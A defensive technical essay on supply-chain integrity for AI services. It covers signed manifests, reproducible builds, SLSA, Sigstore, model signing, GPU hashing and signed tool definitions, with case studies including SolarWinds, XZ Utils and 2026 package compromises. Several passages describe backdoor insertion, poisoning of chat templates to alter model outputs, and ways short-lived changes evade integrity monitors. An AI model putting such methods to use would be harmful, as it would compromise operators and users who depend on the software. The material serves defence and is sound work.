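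If the server is a virtual machine, the operator can combine random checks with a record of writes. Many hypervisors can list the disk blocks that have changed since a given time, a feature that backup programs use to avoid copying everything again. If the approved files are on a separate virtual disk with no logs or temporary files, nothing should write to that disk between releases. Any entry in the list is therefore grounds for an alarm, even if an intruder restored the system prompt after 30 seconds and every hash matches again. The operator has to trust the hypervisor to keep the list correctly, but occasional full checks at random times can reveal altered files that the list missed.

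## 2010–2026: who may sign a manifest, and what a valid signature proves

If someone adds a backdoor before the signer signs the manifest, every later check passes, however often it runs. Tripwire's users ran this risk when they built a baseline on a machine they only believed to be clean. Later attackers exploited the same weakness by tampering with software before its supplier released it. The SolarWinds and XZ Utils attacks show which checks this defeats.

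### SolarWinds

SolarWinds is an American company whose Orion program manages the networks of businesses and government agencies. In December 2020, investigators revealed that its official updates had carried a backdoor for more than eight months. According to Krebs on Security (2021), the intruders first tried their method in October 2019, using modified test code. By February 2020 they were inserting the real backdoor. SolarWinds then signed the result and sent it to customers as an ordinary update. The company estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers installed it.

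The security firm CrowdStrike helped with the investigation, and its *SUNSPOT* describes a program on the build server, the machine that turned Orion's source code into finished software. The program checked every second for a new build of Orion. When one began, it replaced a source file with an altered version, then restored the original after the build ended. It made the swap only if the original file had the hash the intruders expected, probably because a mismatched file could have broken the build and alerted the developers.

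This was a short-lived change on the supplier's machine. In a log that CrowdStrike produced in a test environment, build processes lasted between 24 seconds and just under three minutes. If an Orion build took three minutes, random checks of the source files averaging one an hour would have had a 4.9 percent chance of catching each swap, and the intruders needed only one altered build to reach customers.

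On a customer's machine, the backdoored SolarWinds files had a valid signature and matched the files the company had released, so a signature check and a file comparison would both have passed. Building the same source again on a separate machine might have exposed the attack, because only one of the two builds would have contained the backdoor. That comparison works only if two uncompromised builds produce identical files, and for most software at the time they did not.

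### XZ Utils

XZ Utils is compression software that most Linux systems include. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years doing useful work on it and became one of its maintainers. In February and March 2024, Tan released two versions with a backdoor that could let its owner run commands on other people's servers. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found it after noticing that remote logins to a test machine took half a second longer than usual. He made it public on 29 March, about five weeks after the first bad release.

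The release archive contained a build script that was not in the project's public repository. The script extracted the backdoor from files in the repository that Tan had disguised as test data. Tan was entitled to make releases and signed these, so a signature check would have passed, and so would any comparison of the installed files with hashes taken from the release.

Comparing the archive with the repository would have revealed the extra script. A busy packager might still have dismissed it, because many projects' archives include generated files that are not in the repository. A package built from the repository would have lacked the script, so the backdoor would have stayed inactive. Rebuilding the software from the release archive, however, would have reproduced the backdoor exactly, and the matching hashes would have looked reassuring.

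### The Update Framework

Some of the defenses against such attacks predate these two cases. Academic researchers and developers of the Tor anonymity network published the design of The Update Framework in 2010. It includes rules against rollback and freeze attacks, but its main idea is to divide signing authority among four roles.

- The root keys sign the list of who may sign for each role and how many signatures each role needs.
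- The targets keys sign the names, sizes and hashes of the files, so this role is the closest to the signer of a manifest.
- The snapshot key signs the version numbers of all current lists, so that nobody can combine an old list with a new one.
- The timestamp key signs a short statement of which snapshot is the latest. This signature might expire after a day.

A server needs the timestamp key all the time, so that key is the easiest to steal. A thief with only that key can keep users on an old release for a while but can't add a file. To make users accept a malicious file, the thief needs the targets, snapshot and timestamp keys, or enough root keys to replace them. Owners seldom need the root keys, so they can keep them offline and in different places.

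A role can also have a threshold, the minimum number of its keys that must sign. Suppose that in a given year each key has a 5 percent chance of being stolen and a 5 percent chance of being lost, independently of the other keys.

| Signatures required | A thief can sign | The owner can no longer sign |
|---|---|---|
| One key | 5% | 5% |
| Both of two keys | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| Any two of three keys | 0.7% | 0.7% |
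| Any three of five keys | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Requiring both of two keys protects well against theft, but losing either key locks the owner out. Requiring any two of three keys protects against both theft and lockout better than a single key does.

A valid set of signatures proves that enough holders of the right keys approved these files and that the approval has not expired. This approval relies on the signers knowing what they are signing. SolarWinds could have followed all of these rules and still signed the altered version of Orion, because its staff did not know that the build had changed the program.

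### Binary Authorization for Borg

Borg is the system that starts programs across Google's data centers. Since about 2013, Google has used an internal service called Binary Authorization for Borg, which it described publicly in 2019, to decide what Borg may run. Each program's owners write a policy that can require, for example, that the code came from a certain repository, that someone other than its author reviewed it, and that Google's own build system compiled it.

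The build system signs a record of the source code behind each program. When someone asks Borg to start the program, the service compares this record with the policy and can refuse. It also keeps checking programs after they start. An engineer can override a refusal in an emergency, but the override leaves a record for others to examine.

An ordinary signed manifest proves that one key holder approved the listed files. Google's check also links the files to reviewed source code, so an engineer with a valid account can't put unreviewed code into production alone. Google still has to trust the build system, the people who can edit the policies, and the reviewers. If an author and a reviewer collude, their program will still run, and its record will be accurate.

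### Reproducible builds

Around 2013, developers of the Tor Browser and of Debian, a version of Linux, began changing their software so that anyone who built it from the same source would get the same bytes. Ordinary builds differ for harmless reasons. They may include the time of the build or the name of the folder, or depend on the order the disk lists files. Developers remove these differences or record the details another builder needs to reproduce them. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) reports that more than 96 percent of the packages in one Debian release are reproducible in tests that vary the build environment.

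An argument about signatures, made in work on compressed AI models, applies to all software. A signature proves that a file came from whoever holds the key, but a dishonest builder can validly sign an altered file. Rebuilding the file tests whether it came from the stated source. If two companies build it on separate equipment and get the same hash, an attacker like the one at SolarWinds would have had to compromise both to alter the file.

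The remaining 4 percent are a practical problem. An operator whose AI service uses 500 packages with the same failure rate would see about 20 mismatches without any attack, and somebody would have to explain each one. Even when two builds match, both will contain a backdoor if the source has one or if both builders used the same compromised compiler.

### in-toto

in-toto, which researchers presented in full in 2019, keeps signed records of a build as it happens rather than repeating the build afterward. The project's owner signs a layout that lists the steps from source code to finished package, who may carry out each step, and which files must pass from one step to the next. Whoever carries out a step signs a record of the files' hashes before and after that step.

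If serve.py leaves code review with a hash that begins 5d0c91e2 but the build record lists it with a different hash, verification fails. A layout for XZ Utils could have required every file in the release archive to come from the repository or from a named step. The extra build script would have broken that rule unless Tan controlled the step that produced it.

The SolarWinds attack would have been harder to catch this way. Normally, in-toto hashes the source files before the build command starts and the finished files after it ends, and the intruders changed the source in between. The record would have listed the approved source beside a program that contained the backdoor. However, a layout can require two people to carry out the same step and reject the release if their results differ, which would have exposed the change if the build was reproducible.

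These records are an example of provenance, a signed account of how, where and from what source someone built a file. The in-toto version depends on trusting the owner who signs the layout and on each machine recording its own work accurately.

### Sigstore and public logs

Developers have often leaked or lost their signing keys. Sigstore, which started in 2021, removes the need to store and replace long-lived keys. It ties a signature to an identity, such as an email address or an automated release process. Google recommended in 2023 that producers of AI models use Sigstore.

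1. The signing program creates a new pair of keys.
2. The signer logs in through a company such as Google or GitHub. An automated build presents an identity token from its build platform instead.
3. Sigstore issues a certificate that links this identity to the public key. It is valid for ten minutes.
4. The program signs the file and discards the private key.
5. Sigstore adds the signature and the certificate to a public log.

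The log records the time, so a user can confirm years later that the signer used the key during those ten minutes.

Sigstore's log is a Merkle tree that only grows. In a log of a billion entries, 30 hashes, or 960 bytes, are enough to prove that a particular entry is present. A similar short proof shows that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's, so the log's operator can't delete an entry without being detected. The operator could still show different logs to different people, so independent observers need to compare the logs they receive.

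The log lets the real owner of a name discover false signatures made under it, but does not prevent them. A company that releases a model server twice a month could set an alert for every entry under its own name and investigate a third entry in any month. If nobody watches the log, an impostor's entry can go unnoticed. Users also have to trust Sigstore's certificate authority, the company that handles the login, and whoever has access to the signer's account.

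### The current SLSA levels

In 2021, Google drew on its experience with Borg to publish the first version of Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), a specification that grades how far users can trust a file's provenance. Version 1.2, announced in November 2025 (SLSA, 2025), added a separate scale for the handling of source code. The table follows SLSA's *Build* and *Source*.

| Level | Build track | Source track |
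|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provenance exists, but may be unsigned and is easy to forge | A version control system holds the source |
| 2 | A hosted build platform creates and signs the provenance | The system keeps the history of changes and records how people made them |
| 3 | The platform also keeps builds from affecting one another and keeps signing secrets away from the build's own steps | The organization enforces its technical controls continuously |
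| 4 | No such level | Two trusted people review every change to protected branches |

Build Level 2 protects against tampering with files after the build, and Level 3 also protects against tampering during it. Both rely on the build platform, so an intruder who controls the platform, as at SolarWinds, can make it sign false provenance. SLSA is drafting another track that would check the build machine against known good values when it starts. Its highest level calls for hardware attestation, so the build machine would undergo the same kind of test as a deployed host.

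### TanStack and Mistral, May 2026

TanStack is a family of JavaScript libraries for building websites. On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in about six minutes, according to OSV's advisory *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026). The packages stole passwords and keys from the computers that installed them, then used those credentials to publish infected versions of other packages. SLSA (2026) counts more than 170 packages in the wider outbreak, which observers called Mini Shai-Hulud after a worm that spread the same way in 2025.

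All the malicious TanStack packages came with valid signed provenance. The attackers had placed their code in a cache of files that the project's release process later reused. The code ran inside that process, took its temporary identity token and used it to publish the packages. The provenance correctly named TanStack's repository, its release process and GitHub's build machines, so a user who checked for all three would have accepted the packages. Sigstore's short-lived credentials did not prevent this, because the attackers needed only minutes.

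Several reports said that the packages had SLSA Build Level 3 provenance. The SLSA project replies that they had Level 2, because Level 3 does not allow one build to put false entries in another's cache. The project is defending its own standard, but the published requirements support it. The project also concedes that an attacker who fully controls the code inside a trusted build can still produce provenance that meets the rules.

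Two other checks could have caught the malicious packages. Both release runs that published them failed, and SLSA says an alert for packages published by failed runs would have gone off within minutes. An independent rebuild would not have used the poisoned cache, so its packages would have differed from the malicious ones.

The outbreak also reached the French AI company Mistral, whose libraries let programs call its models. Mistral (2026) traced its part of the incident to one developer's device and found no effect on its main infrastructure. The malicious Python release stayed online for about three hours. According to GitLab's *GHSA-wx9m-wx4f-4cmg* (2026), this version matched no commit and no run of the release process in Mistral's repository, so a user who required provenance from that process would have rejected it.

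### LiteLLM, March 2026

LiteLLM is a Python library that gives programs a common way to call many companies' AI models. In March 2026, attackers bypassed the project's release process and used a stolen publishing token to upload two malicious versions to PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the token's theft to a compromised security scanner that the project ran as part of that process.

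The two first-hand accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. The longer figure is more plausible, because PyPI also counted more than 119,000 downloads of the bad versions. At the normal rate of about 1,700 installations a minute, all versions together would have been installed only about 68,000 times in 40 minutes.

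An operator who rebuilt an AI service's container image that morning could have installed the malicious library, listed its hash in a new manifest and signed it. Every random check would then have confirmed that the library was still in place. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 percent of installations took the newest version. LiteLLM's official container image used fixed versions of its dependencies and was unaffected.

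PyPI recommends using a lock file that lists the approved hash of every package, so that the installer refuses any file that doesn't match. Specifying only a version number is weaker, because an attacker with a stolen token could add a malicious file to an old, trusted release. In July 2026, PyPI blocked this attack by rejecting new files for releases more than 14 days old (quoted in Willison, 2026).

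A lock file doesn't help if the operator updates it during the attack, so PyPI also suggests waiting, for example three days, before installing a new version. That delay would have avoided the malicious LiteLLM and Mistral releases, which were removed within hours, but not the compromised releases of XZ Utils or SolarWinds. Waiting also delays urgent security fixes unless the operator makes an exception for them.

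After the attack, LiteLLM computed the hashes of 20 earlier Python releases, compared their contents with the corresponding versions in its repository, and found that all of them matched. The same comparison could have exposed the XZ Utils backdoor, and a supplier can run it before every release.

Once a supplier announces the hash of a malicious file, an operator who has kept every manifest can search them to learn within seconds which releases included the file and which machines ran those releases. From then on, the monitor can also raise an alarm for that hash, even if a validly signed manifest lists it.

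### One change, from review to a running container

Suppose an engineer at a company with a chatbot wants to edit config.json to raise the limit on unapproved tool calls from 5 to 6. A well-protected release could go like this.

1. The engineer proposes the change, and a colleague reviews and approves it. The source control system records both names and the exact version of the code, called a commit.
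2. The build platform fetches that commit, builds a container image and signs provenance that includes the image's hash.
3. A release program makes the manifest. It copies the image's hash from the provenance and adds the hashes of the weights and the system prompt, a version number and an expiry date.
4. A verification service confirms that the review, the provenance and the test results all concern the same commit. Two release managers then sign the manifest.
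5. The system that starts containers enforces the manifest. It checks the signatures and refuses to start an image whose hash the manifest does not list.
6. The monitor compares the deployed files with the same manifest at random times and raises an alarm if they differ.

In step 3, the release program must identify the image by its hash. Image names such as "release-14" are labels that people with access can move to another image, so a program that looked up the image by name could put a substitute in the manifest.

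The release managers in step 4 can't judge a 64-digit hash by reading it. They can confirm that the company meant to release this commit, but they depend on the verification service to establish that the hash belongs to that commit. If an intruder controls the service, two honest managers may sign a bad manifest. Each manager should therefore run the verification on a separate machine, so that the second signature provides some independent evidence that the hash is correct.

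Step 5 could require the container system to examine all this evidence again each time it starts a container. SLSA also lets a trusted verifier check the evidence once and sign a verification summary of the result. This is faster, but the verifier's key then becomes as valuable to an attacker as the key that signs the manifest.

### Configuration drift

Files can also differ from the baseline without any attack, which engineers call configuration drift. For example, an engineer may fix a fault by hand and forget to add the fix to the repository, or an update may fail on 4 of 300 machines.

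With deployment tools such as Puppet and Argo CD, an operator declares how machines should be set up, usually in files in a repository. The tool compares the actual state with the declared one and can restore whatever differs. Puppet does this every 30 minutes by default, so an intruder's edit to a configuration file it manages will usually last half an hour at most.

A deployment tool does something similar to file integrity checking, but it is a poor replacement for a monitor because it treats the declared state as correct. An intruder who can edit the repository can use the tool to spread a bad setting to all 300 machines. A monitor with a separately signed manifest would report that change on each of them.

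The tools also check less of the system. Puppet normally manages only declared files, so it would not detect an added logging.py. Kubernetes compares a container's declared settings with the recorded ones but does not hash the files inside it, so it would not detect an edit to the system prompt made from a command line in the running container.

Automatic repair can also hide an attack. If the tool restores an altered prompt before the monitor's next check, the monitor detects nothing, and the only evidence may be one line in the tool's log among hundreds of routine corrections. To keep both repairs and alarms, an operator can have the tool send the monitor a copy of each altered file before replacing it. The monitor can then raise an alarm for any correction that is not part of a planned release.

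### Does signing only move trust to the key holder?

A skeptic could object that these signatures leave users trusting whoever holds the keys, and that attackers will target that person. SLSA partly supports this objection, stating that Level 3 moves trust from each developer to the build platform and, on GitHub, also to whoever controls a shared release process.

OpenAI faced this risk in May 2026. *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the malware reached two employees' devices and, through them, some of the company's source code repositories, which contained the signing certificates for its applications. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had misused the certificates, but it replaced them all and required Mac users to update their applications by 12 June.

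Thresholds protect well against the theft of a single key, but less well against an attack that reaches several key holders at once, as this one reached two employees. The 0.7 percent chance for two keys out of three holds only if thefts are independent. If there is also a 1 percent chance that one malicious package steals every key, no threshold can bring the total risk below 1 percent. Key holders therefore need different kinds of equipment, and at least one should keep the key on a device that never installs public packages.

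Two-person approval has a similar weakness. It works against one dishonest employee or one stolen account if the second person reads the change carefully. In the XZ Utils case, Tan had become one of the trusted people, and a co-reviewer would have had to notice a backdoor inside what looked like test data. Requiring two-person approval for the release archive as well as the repository would still have made the attack harder, because Tan could not have added the build script alone.

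Outside records help when these precautions fail. Apple scans Mac applications before they reach users, a process it calls notarization, and by default macOS blocks new applications that have not passed. OpenAI worked with Apple to stop new notarizations under the old certificate, so a thief with the key could not easily have used it. OpenAI also reviewed every past notarization under its certificates and found no unexpected ones. A public log lets anyone who signs manifests do the same kind of review, provided the monitor rejects manifests that are not in the log. Otherwise a thief could sign a manifest and deliver it straight to the host, leaving no entry for the key's owner to find.

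## 2023–2026: signing and hashing model files

Signing works well for ordinary software partly because the files are small and users run the same files the publisher signed. The weights of a large AI model, by contrast, can take minutes to read, and many people run a compressed copy that someone else made from the original. A signing format designed for models appeared in 2025.

### The OpenSSF Model Signing format

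In April 2025 Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer released the first stable version of a library for signing models. It treats a model as a directory of files and writes the signature to a separate file, normally model.sig. Because this "detached" signature leaves the model's files unchanged, existing software can still load them.

The signature file has three layers, one inside another. For the four-file deployment used as an example earlier, it would look roughly like this:

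```
model.sig (Sigstore bundle)
├── verification material: public key or certificates, any log entry
└── envelope
    ├── signature
    └── payload: in-toto statement
        ├── config.json           a81f3b67
        ├── serve.py              5d0c91e2
        ├── tokenizer.json        c37720fa
        ├── weights.safetensors   19be64d8
        └── optional metadata
```

The innermost layer is the manifest, which lists each file's path within the directory and its hash. The library can compute the hashes with SHA-256 or BLAKE2. It writes the manifest as an in-toto statement, the same kind of record that in-toto uses for the steps of a software build.

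The middle layer, a Dead Simple Signing Envelope, keeps the statement and its signature in one file. The signature covers the statement's exact bytes and a label for its type, so nobody can pass off a signed record of one type as another.

The outer layer holds what a verifier needs to check the signature. For a Sigstore signature, this includes the short-lived certificate, the time of signing and proof that the signature is in the public log.

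The signer has four choices of key. The simplest is a bare key pair. A self-signed certificate adds a name to the key, but only the signer vouches for that name. A certificate authority, either public or run by the company, can vouch for it instead. The fourth is Sigstore, which Google recommends as the default.

The monitor needs its own record of accepted signers and can't rely on the key or certificate inside the bundle, because anyone who replaces model.sig can include their own key.

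The metadata can include a version number, the training settings or details of the data. NVIDIA describes all of this as optional, so a manifest in this format may lack the version number that a monitor needs to detect a rollback.

When one file changes, the signer needs a new manifest and a new signature, but can reuse the hashes of the other files. Red Hat contrasts this with signing a model as one large package, where a user who needs only the tokenizer still has to download and verify everything.

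### Adoption

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has used the format to sign every model it publishes in NGC, its online catalogue of AI software. It calls itself the first major model hub to offer such signatures. These models have a "Signed" badge in the catalogue, and users can verify them with the open-source tool.

NVIDIA tells users to download the model, the signature and the public certificate from its own service. An intruder who controlled that service could replace all three. A company that had kept the certificate from an earlier download would notice the difference.

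NVIDIA signs a model just before publication, so a model altered between training and signing would still get a valid signature. Google recommends signing during training, which leaves less time for an unnoticed change but still works only if nobody has compromised the training machines.

Google helped build and promote the library. Its announcement describes plans to add signing to the upload process of model hubs, but does not commit Google to signing its own models. IBM provides signatures for its Granite models. In October 2026, Liu and Tsai still named the Sigstore project and NGC as their examples of model signing, and described the field as in the process of adopting it.

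Operators can't yet expect every model in a public collection to be signed. They can still test an unsigned model, make a manifest and sign it themselves, but that signature isn't evidence of where the model came from.

### The time needed to hash 500 gigabytes

SHA-256 processes a file's blocks in sequence, so the work on one file can't be split across processor cores, and the speed of a single core limits how fast it can be hashed. In *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, Spoczynski and Melara (2025) estimate that an ordinary processor would need 50 to 100 hours to hash 10,000 models of 50 gigabytes one after another, which is 1.4 to 2.8 gigabytes a second. At 2 gigabytes a second, a 500-gigabyte model would take 4 minutes and 10 seconds.

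Gan and Ghodsi (2025) report much slower hashing in *Sentry*, where an 8.6-gigabyte model took up to 26 seconds, depending on the hash function. At that rate, 500 gigabytes would take 25 minutes. The range is wide partly because many modern processors have special instructions for SHA-256 but not for other hash functions.

Publishers usually split large models into several files, which makes it easy to hash them on more than one core. According to Red Hat, the model repository Hugging Face recommended files of about 20 gigabytes in 2025 and accepted none above 50. Eight cores can hash a 500-gigabyte model, split into 25 files of 20 gigabytes, in about 40 seconds, because each file takes one core ten seconds and 25 files require four rounds.

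If the monitor divides the files into small blocks instead, all eight cores stay busy until the end and the time falls to 31 seconds. The monitor then combines the block hashes in a Merkle tree. The root of that tree differs from the ordinary SHA-256 hash of the same file, so the manifest has to record the method and the block size.

These times assume that storage can supply data as fast as the processor can hash it. Eight cores can hash 16 gigabytes a second, but a disk that delivers 2 gigabytes a second needs 250 seconds to supply the model, and extra cores would be idle for most of that time.

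### Hashing on graphics processors

Large models normally run on graphics processors (GPUs), and some systems copy weights straight from storage into GPU memory, bypassing the main processor. In those systems, checking the weights on the main processor would require an extra transfer. Gan and Ghodsi, at Purdue University, designed Sentry to hash the weights on the GPU when they arrive.

Sentry divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes and gives each block to a separate thread. A second program combines the hashes into a Merkle tree. A complication is that the layers of a loaded model lie scattered around GPU memory. Gan and Ghodsi tried three ways of dealing with this:

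- Copying all the layers into one continuous area first, which needs as much extra memory as the model itself.
- Hashing each layer separately, which gives a hash for every layer but is usually slowest.
- Hashing the layers where they lie, with a small table that tells each thread where to find its block. This was usually the fastest way, and it needed only 54 megabytes of extra memory for the 8.6-gigabyte model.

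Separate hashes are useful after fine-tuning, in which developers retrain part of a model, because a verifier can confirm that the layers meant to stay fixed have not changed.

Gan and Ghodsi report that a GPU computed SHA-3 hashes up to 269 times as fast as a CPU. For SHA-256, which CPUs handle much better, the speedup ranged from 1.1 to 30 times on their main test GPU and reached 52 times on an NVIDIA A100, a data-center GPU, with the largest model. The CPU baseline hashed the data in sequence even though the test machine had 64 cores, so a well-designed parallel check on the CPU would have narrowed the gap.

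The largest model in these tests was 8.6 gigabytes. If the 52-fold speedup also applied to a 500-gigabyte model, hashing would take about five seconds instead of 250. Such a model would have to be spread over several GPUs, a setup Gan and Ghodsi did not test.

Sentry protects against changes in transit, at the model hub or on the user's disk, until the weights enter GPU memory. This protection depends on the machine that runs the check, the people who sign, and the system that links keys to identities all being trustworthy. When Sentry signs a model, it copies the private key into GPU memory, so a publisher who keeps keys on a separate security device would need to sign elsewhere.

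Spoczynski and Melara, at Intel Labs, propose a similar system that would work on GPUs from different makers. It can handle a model too large for one GPU by loading a piece, hashing it, freeing the memory and loading the next. When an operator has many variants of one model, the system hashes their shared parts only once.

They say that GPU hashing reduces the time for a 100-gigabyte model from minutes to seconds, and elsewhere they give a figure of less than a millisecond per gigabyte. The second figure can't include the time to move the data to the GPU. They estimate that the connection between main memory and a GPU carries 32 gigabytes a second, so transferring a 500-gigabyte model takes about 16 seconds.

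This design aims to trust less of the machine by treating the host's operating system and storage as possibly hostile. It relies on Intel processors that can isolate a virtual machine from the software beneath it. The GPU must also be inside the protected area, which depended on hardware features that were still to come in 2025. Spoczynski and Melara list hardware attestation and tamper-proof verification as future capabilities.

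They also argue that checking and running a model on the same GPU leaves no time for anyone to change the model in between. But their sample code reads the model file once to hash it and again to load it, so somebody could swap the file between the two reads. A safe loader has to hash the same copy it uses.

### How often a full check can run

Suppose an operator allows checks of a 500-gigabyte model to run for a tenth of the time, at random moments. The table shows how often, on average, the monitor can check the model, and its chance of catching a ten-minute change to one file.

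| Hashing speed | Storage speed | Time for one check | Average interval | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One core, 0.33 GB/s | 2 GB/s | 25 min | 4 h 11 min | 4% |
| One core, 2 GB/s | 2 GB/s | 4 min 10 s | 42 min | 21% |
| Eight cores, 16 GB/s | 2 GB/s | 4 min 10 s | 42 min | 21% |
| Eight cores, 16 GB/s | 10 GB/s | 50 s | 8 min 20 s | 70% |

Replacing a slow hash function with a fast one raises the chance from 4 to 21 percent. After that, only faster storage helps. A GPU would do no better than eight cores in the last two rows, because the same disk would limit its speed.

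GPU hashing is therefore most useful when a service starts, because the service has to move all the weights to the GPU anyway. Hashing them on arrival adds little time, so the operator can run a full check at every start. Between starts, the monitor can rely on random sampling of the weights and run full checks as often as the storage allows.

If 300 hosts load their weights from one shared copy and each host checks that copy every hour, the storage has to deliver 42 gigabytes a second for the checks alone. A single hourly check of the shared copy is just as effective, provided that an intruder can't direct a host to a different copy.

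### Signing only part of a release

This speed doesn't help if the manifest omits the altered file. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) demonstrated an attack that leaves a model's weights unchanged and alters only the text files that surround it. These files include the templates that arrange the model's input, the scripts that process its output, and metadata files with settings.

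In the main test, on five recent models, the attack's effect appeared in 91 to 100 percent of outputs when there was no defense. When the researchers assumed that the publisher had signed the weights, containers and software packages, but not the templates and metadata, the effect still appeared in 75 to 82 percent.

The signatures probably didn't cause that drop, since they covered only files that the attack didn't touch. Arif and colleagues attribute results below 100 percent to how outputs were formatted, read and filtered. The safer conclusion is that partial signing left the attack working most of the time.

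When the signature covers the whole release, including templates and metadata, any change makes verification fail, which blocks the attack. This follows from how signatures work, so it did not need a separate experiment. The user still has to require the original publisher's signature.

Arif and colleagues also recommend checking the template while the model is in use. Their software compares the template with a trusted hash before using it, stops if they differ, and records which version ran. A template edited after startup would then fail at the next request rather than at the next scheduled check.

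Their software ignores differences in spacing so that harmless reformatting doesn't stop the service. They acknowledge that such a rule can be too strict or too loose. In Python, for example, the spaces at the start of a line help determine when that line runs, so ignoring them could miss a change in what the code does. Hashing the exact bytes avoids this problem, but then even a cosmetic edit needs a new release.

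### Quantized models

A publisher's signature also doesn't help when the user runs a different file from the one signed. Many people who run models on their own computers use quantized versions, which store the weights with less precision to save memory. A model with seven billion weights is about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, and a little over 4 gigabytes in a typical 4-bit version. Someone other than the original developer usually makes the quantized version.

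Liu and Tsai wanted to know whether an outsider could confirm that a quantized model file came from the stated original model. The obvious test is to repeat the conversion and compare the hashes, as with reproducible builds of ordinary software. In August 2026 they took the 200 most downloaded Hugging Face repositories that offered models in GGUF, a common file format for quantized models. Two contained no GGUF weights, which left 198 repositories from 61 publishers.

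The protocol required a record of the original weights, any calibration data, and the conversion program's version and build environment. None of the 198 repositories met this requirement, and 148 of them lacked only the record of the version and build environment.

The result measures record-keeping, and a 100% failure rate was certain because the GGUF file format has no field for the build environment. Liu and Tsai also searched the repositories' descriptions and found that 19 named the version of the conversion program, but none gave the compiler, processor type or floating-point setting.

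#### Why the floating-point setting matters

Quantization divides the weights into small blocks and gives each block a scale. It replaces each weight with a small whole number, or code, and multiplying the code by the scale gives back an approximate weight. For example, a weight of 0.131 gets the code 7 and becomes 0.140 if the scale is 0.020, but gets the code 6 and becomes 0.126 if the scale is 0.021.

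The conversion program tries several scales for each block and keeps the one with the smallest total error. Tiny rounding differences can change which scale it keeps. Many of these calculations have the form a × b + c. Some processors can compute this in one step and round only at the end, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition.

Suppose a computer keeps three significant decimal digits and calculates 1.11 × 1.11 − 1.23. The exact product is 1.2321. If the computer rounds it to 1.23 before subtracting, the answer is 0. If it rounds only at the end, the answer is 0.0021.

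Combining the two operations in this way is called floating-point contraction. Liu and Tsai converted the same model on an Apple computer, where the compiler used contraction by default, and on an ordinary x86 computer, where it did not. Three of the four quantized formats had different bytes on the two computers. When Liu and Tsai turned contraction off, all four matched.

Turning it off barely affected quality. A standard measure of how badly the model predicts text rose from 10.744 to 10.750, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. An open proposal would make this the default in llama.cpp, the conversion program in the study, but its developers had not adopted it by September 2026.

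#### Rebuilding eight files

Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce eight files from four of the repositories, all by a publisher who disclosed more than most. They reproduced one using only the descriptions. They supplied two missing details, the floating-point setting and the precision the publisher had chosen for each part of the model. With these, they reproduced seven of the eight on x86 and five on the Apple computer.

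The precision settings were missing because a label such as "Q4_K_M" describes a whole file, while the publisher had kept some parts at higher precision than the standard recipe does. The file that neither machine could reproduce came from an older version of the program, which was tailored to the processor of the computer that built it. Two more files failed on the Apple computer only because it stored blocks of zeros with different codes, which changed the hashes but not the values of the weights.

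Calibration data caused another problem. Publishers often run the model on sample text to find out which weights matter most, and the conversion program uses the results. When Liu and Tsai repeated this step for one model with the same sample text, none of the 186 sets of results matched exactly. The typical difference was about 0.0056%, but it changed 141 of the quantized model's 335 parts. A verifier therefore needs the publisher's own calibration file.

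#### What the manifest should bind

The developer's signature on the original weights doesn't say which quantized file is correct, and a signature by whoever made the smaller file only identifies that person. Liu and Tsai propose that whoever does the conversion should sign a manifest that commits them to:

- the hash of the full-precision weights
- the precision and method used for each part of the model
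- the hash of the exact calibration file
- the program version, compiler, processor type and floating-point setting
- the tokenizer, chat template and other metadata.

Independent parties could then repeat the conversion and publish whether the result matched. Users would not have to do the work themselves.

Exact matching matters because ordinary differences between machines can hide tampering. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, about two million small random changes could pass as platform differences under the statistical test that Liu and Tsai tried. They also built a targeted change that the test did not detect. If conversions without tampering always produce the same bytes, changing even one weight changes the hash.

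The comparison covered only the weights, because the conversion program writes local folder names into the file's metadata. A GGUF file's metadata also contains the chat template, so a verifier has to compare the template separately. Repeating the conversion won't detect a malicious original model, since a faithful conversion of a malicious model also gives a matching hash.

An operator can avoid much of this difficulty by quantizing the model in-house. They verify the developer's signature on the original, run the conversion on a machine they trust, test the result and put its hash in their own manifest. Liu and Tsai ran each of 16 configurations ten times, and the same program on the same machine always produced the same file, so the operator can repeat the conversion later if anyone questions it.

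### Signed manifests for tools

AI agents also rely on files that the operator may not control. Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard, to connect to outside tools such as a database or a payment service. Each tool comes with a definition, which the model uses to determine what the tool does and what input it needs. If another company's server supplies that definition, the company can change it after the operator has approved it, and a check of the operator's own files will not detect the change.

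*ETDI* (2025) proposes that tool providers sign each tool's definition and give it a version that can't change. The signature covers the description of the inputs, the permissions and other metadata. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of MCP security, recommends verifying the signature both when the agent loads the tool and each time it calls the tool. If the definition changed after approval, verification would then fail at the next call. The provider could still change the tool's program without changing its definition.

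Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues (2026) go further in *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* by signing a small manifest for every call, such as an agent's request to analyze a list of financial transactions.

1. The system writes a manifest with the task, the tool's name, the access it needs and the time.
2. It checks the manifest against the operator's rules. For example, this agent may read transactions but not make payments.
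3. If the manifest passes, a protected signing component signs its hash. The model never has access to the key.
4. A verifier checks the signature and adds the manifest to a log that reveals any later alteration.
5. The tool runs.

In tests of four kinds of application, verification took 3.8 to 4.8 milliseconds on average, and at most 9.4 milliseconds on small devices. The whole process reduced the number of calls handled per second by less than 5 percent. For an agent that makes 50 calls during a task, verification would add about a quarter of a second.

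Jamshidi and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. Without signatures, it accepted 18.7 percent of invalid manifests, compared with 0.8 percent for the full system. Without the time check, it detected 22.8 percent of attempts to reuse an old manifest, down from 99.1 percent.

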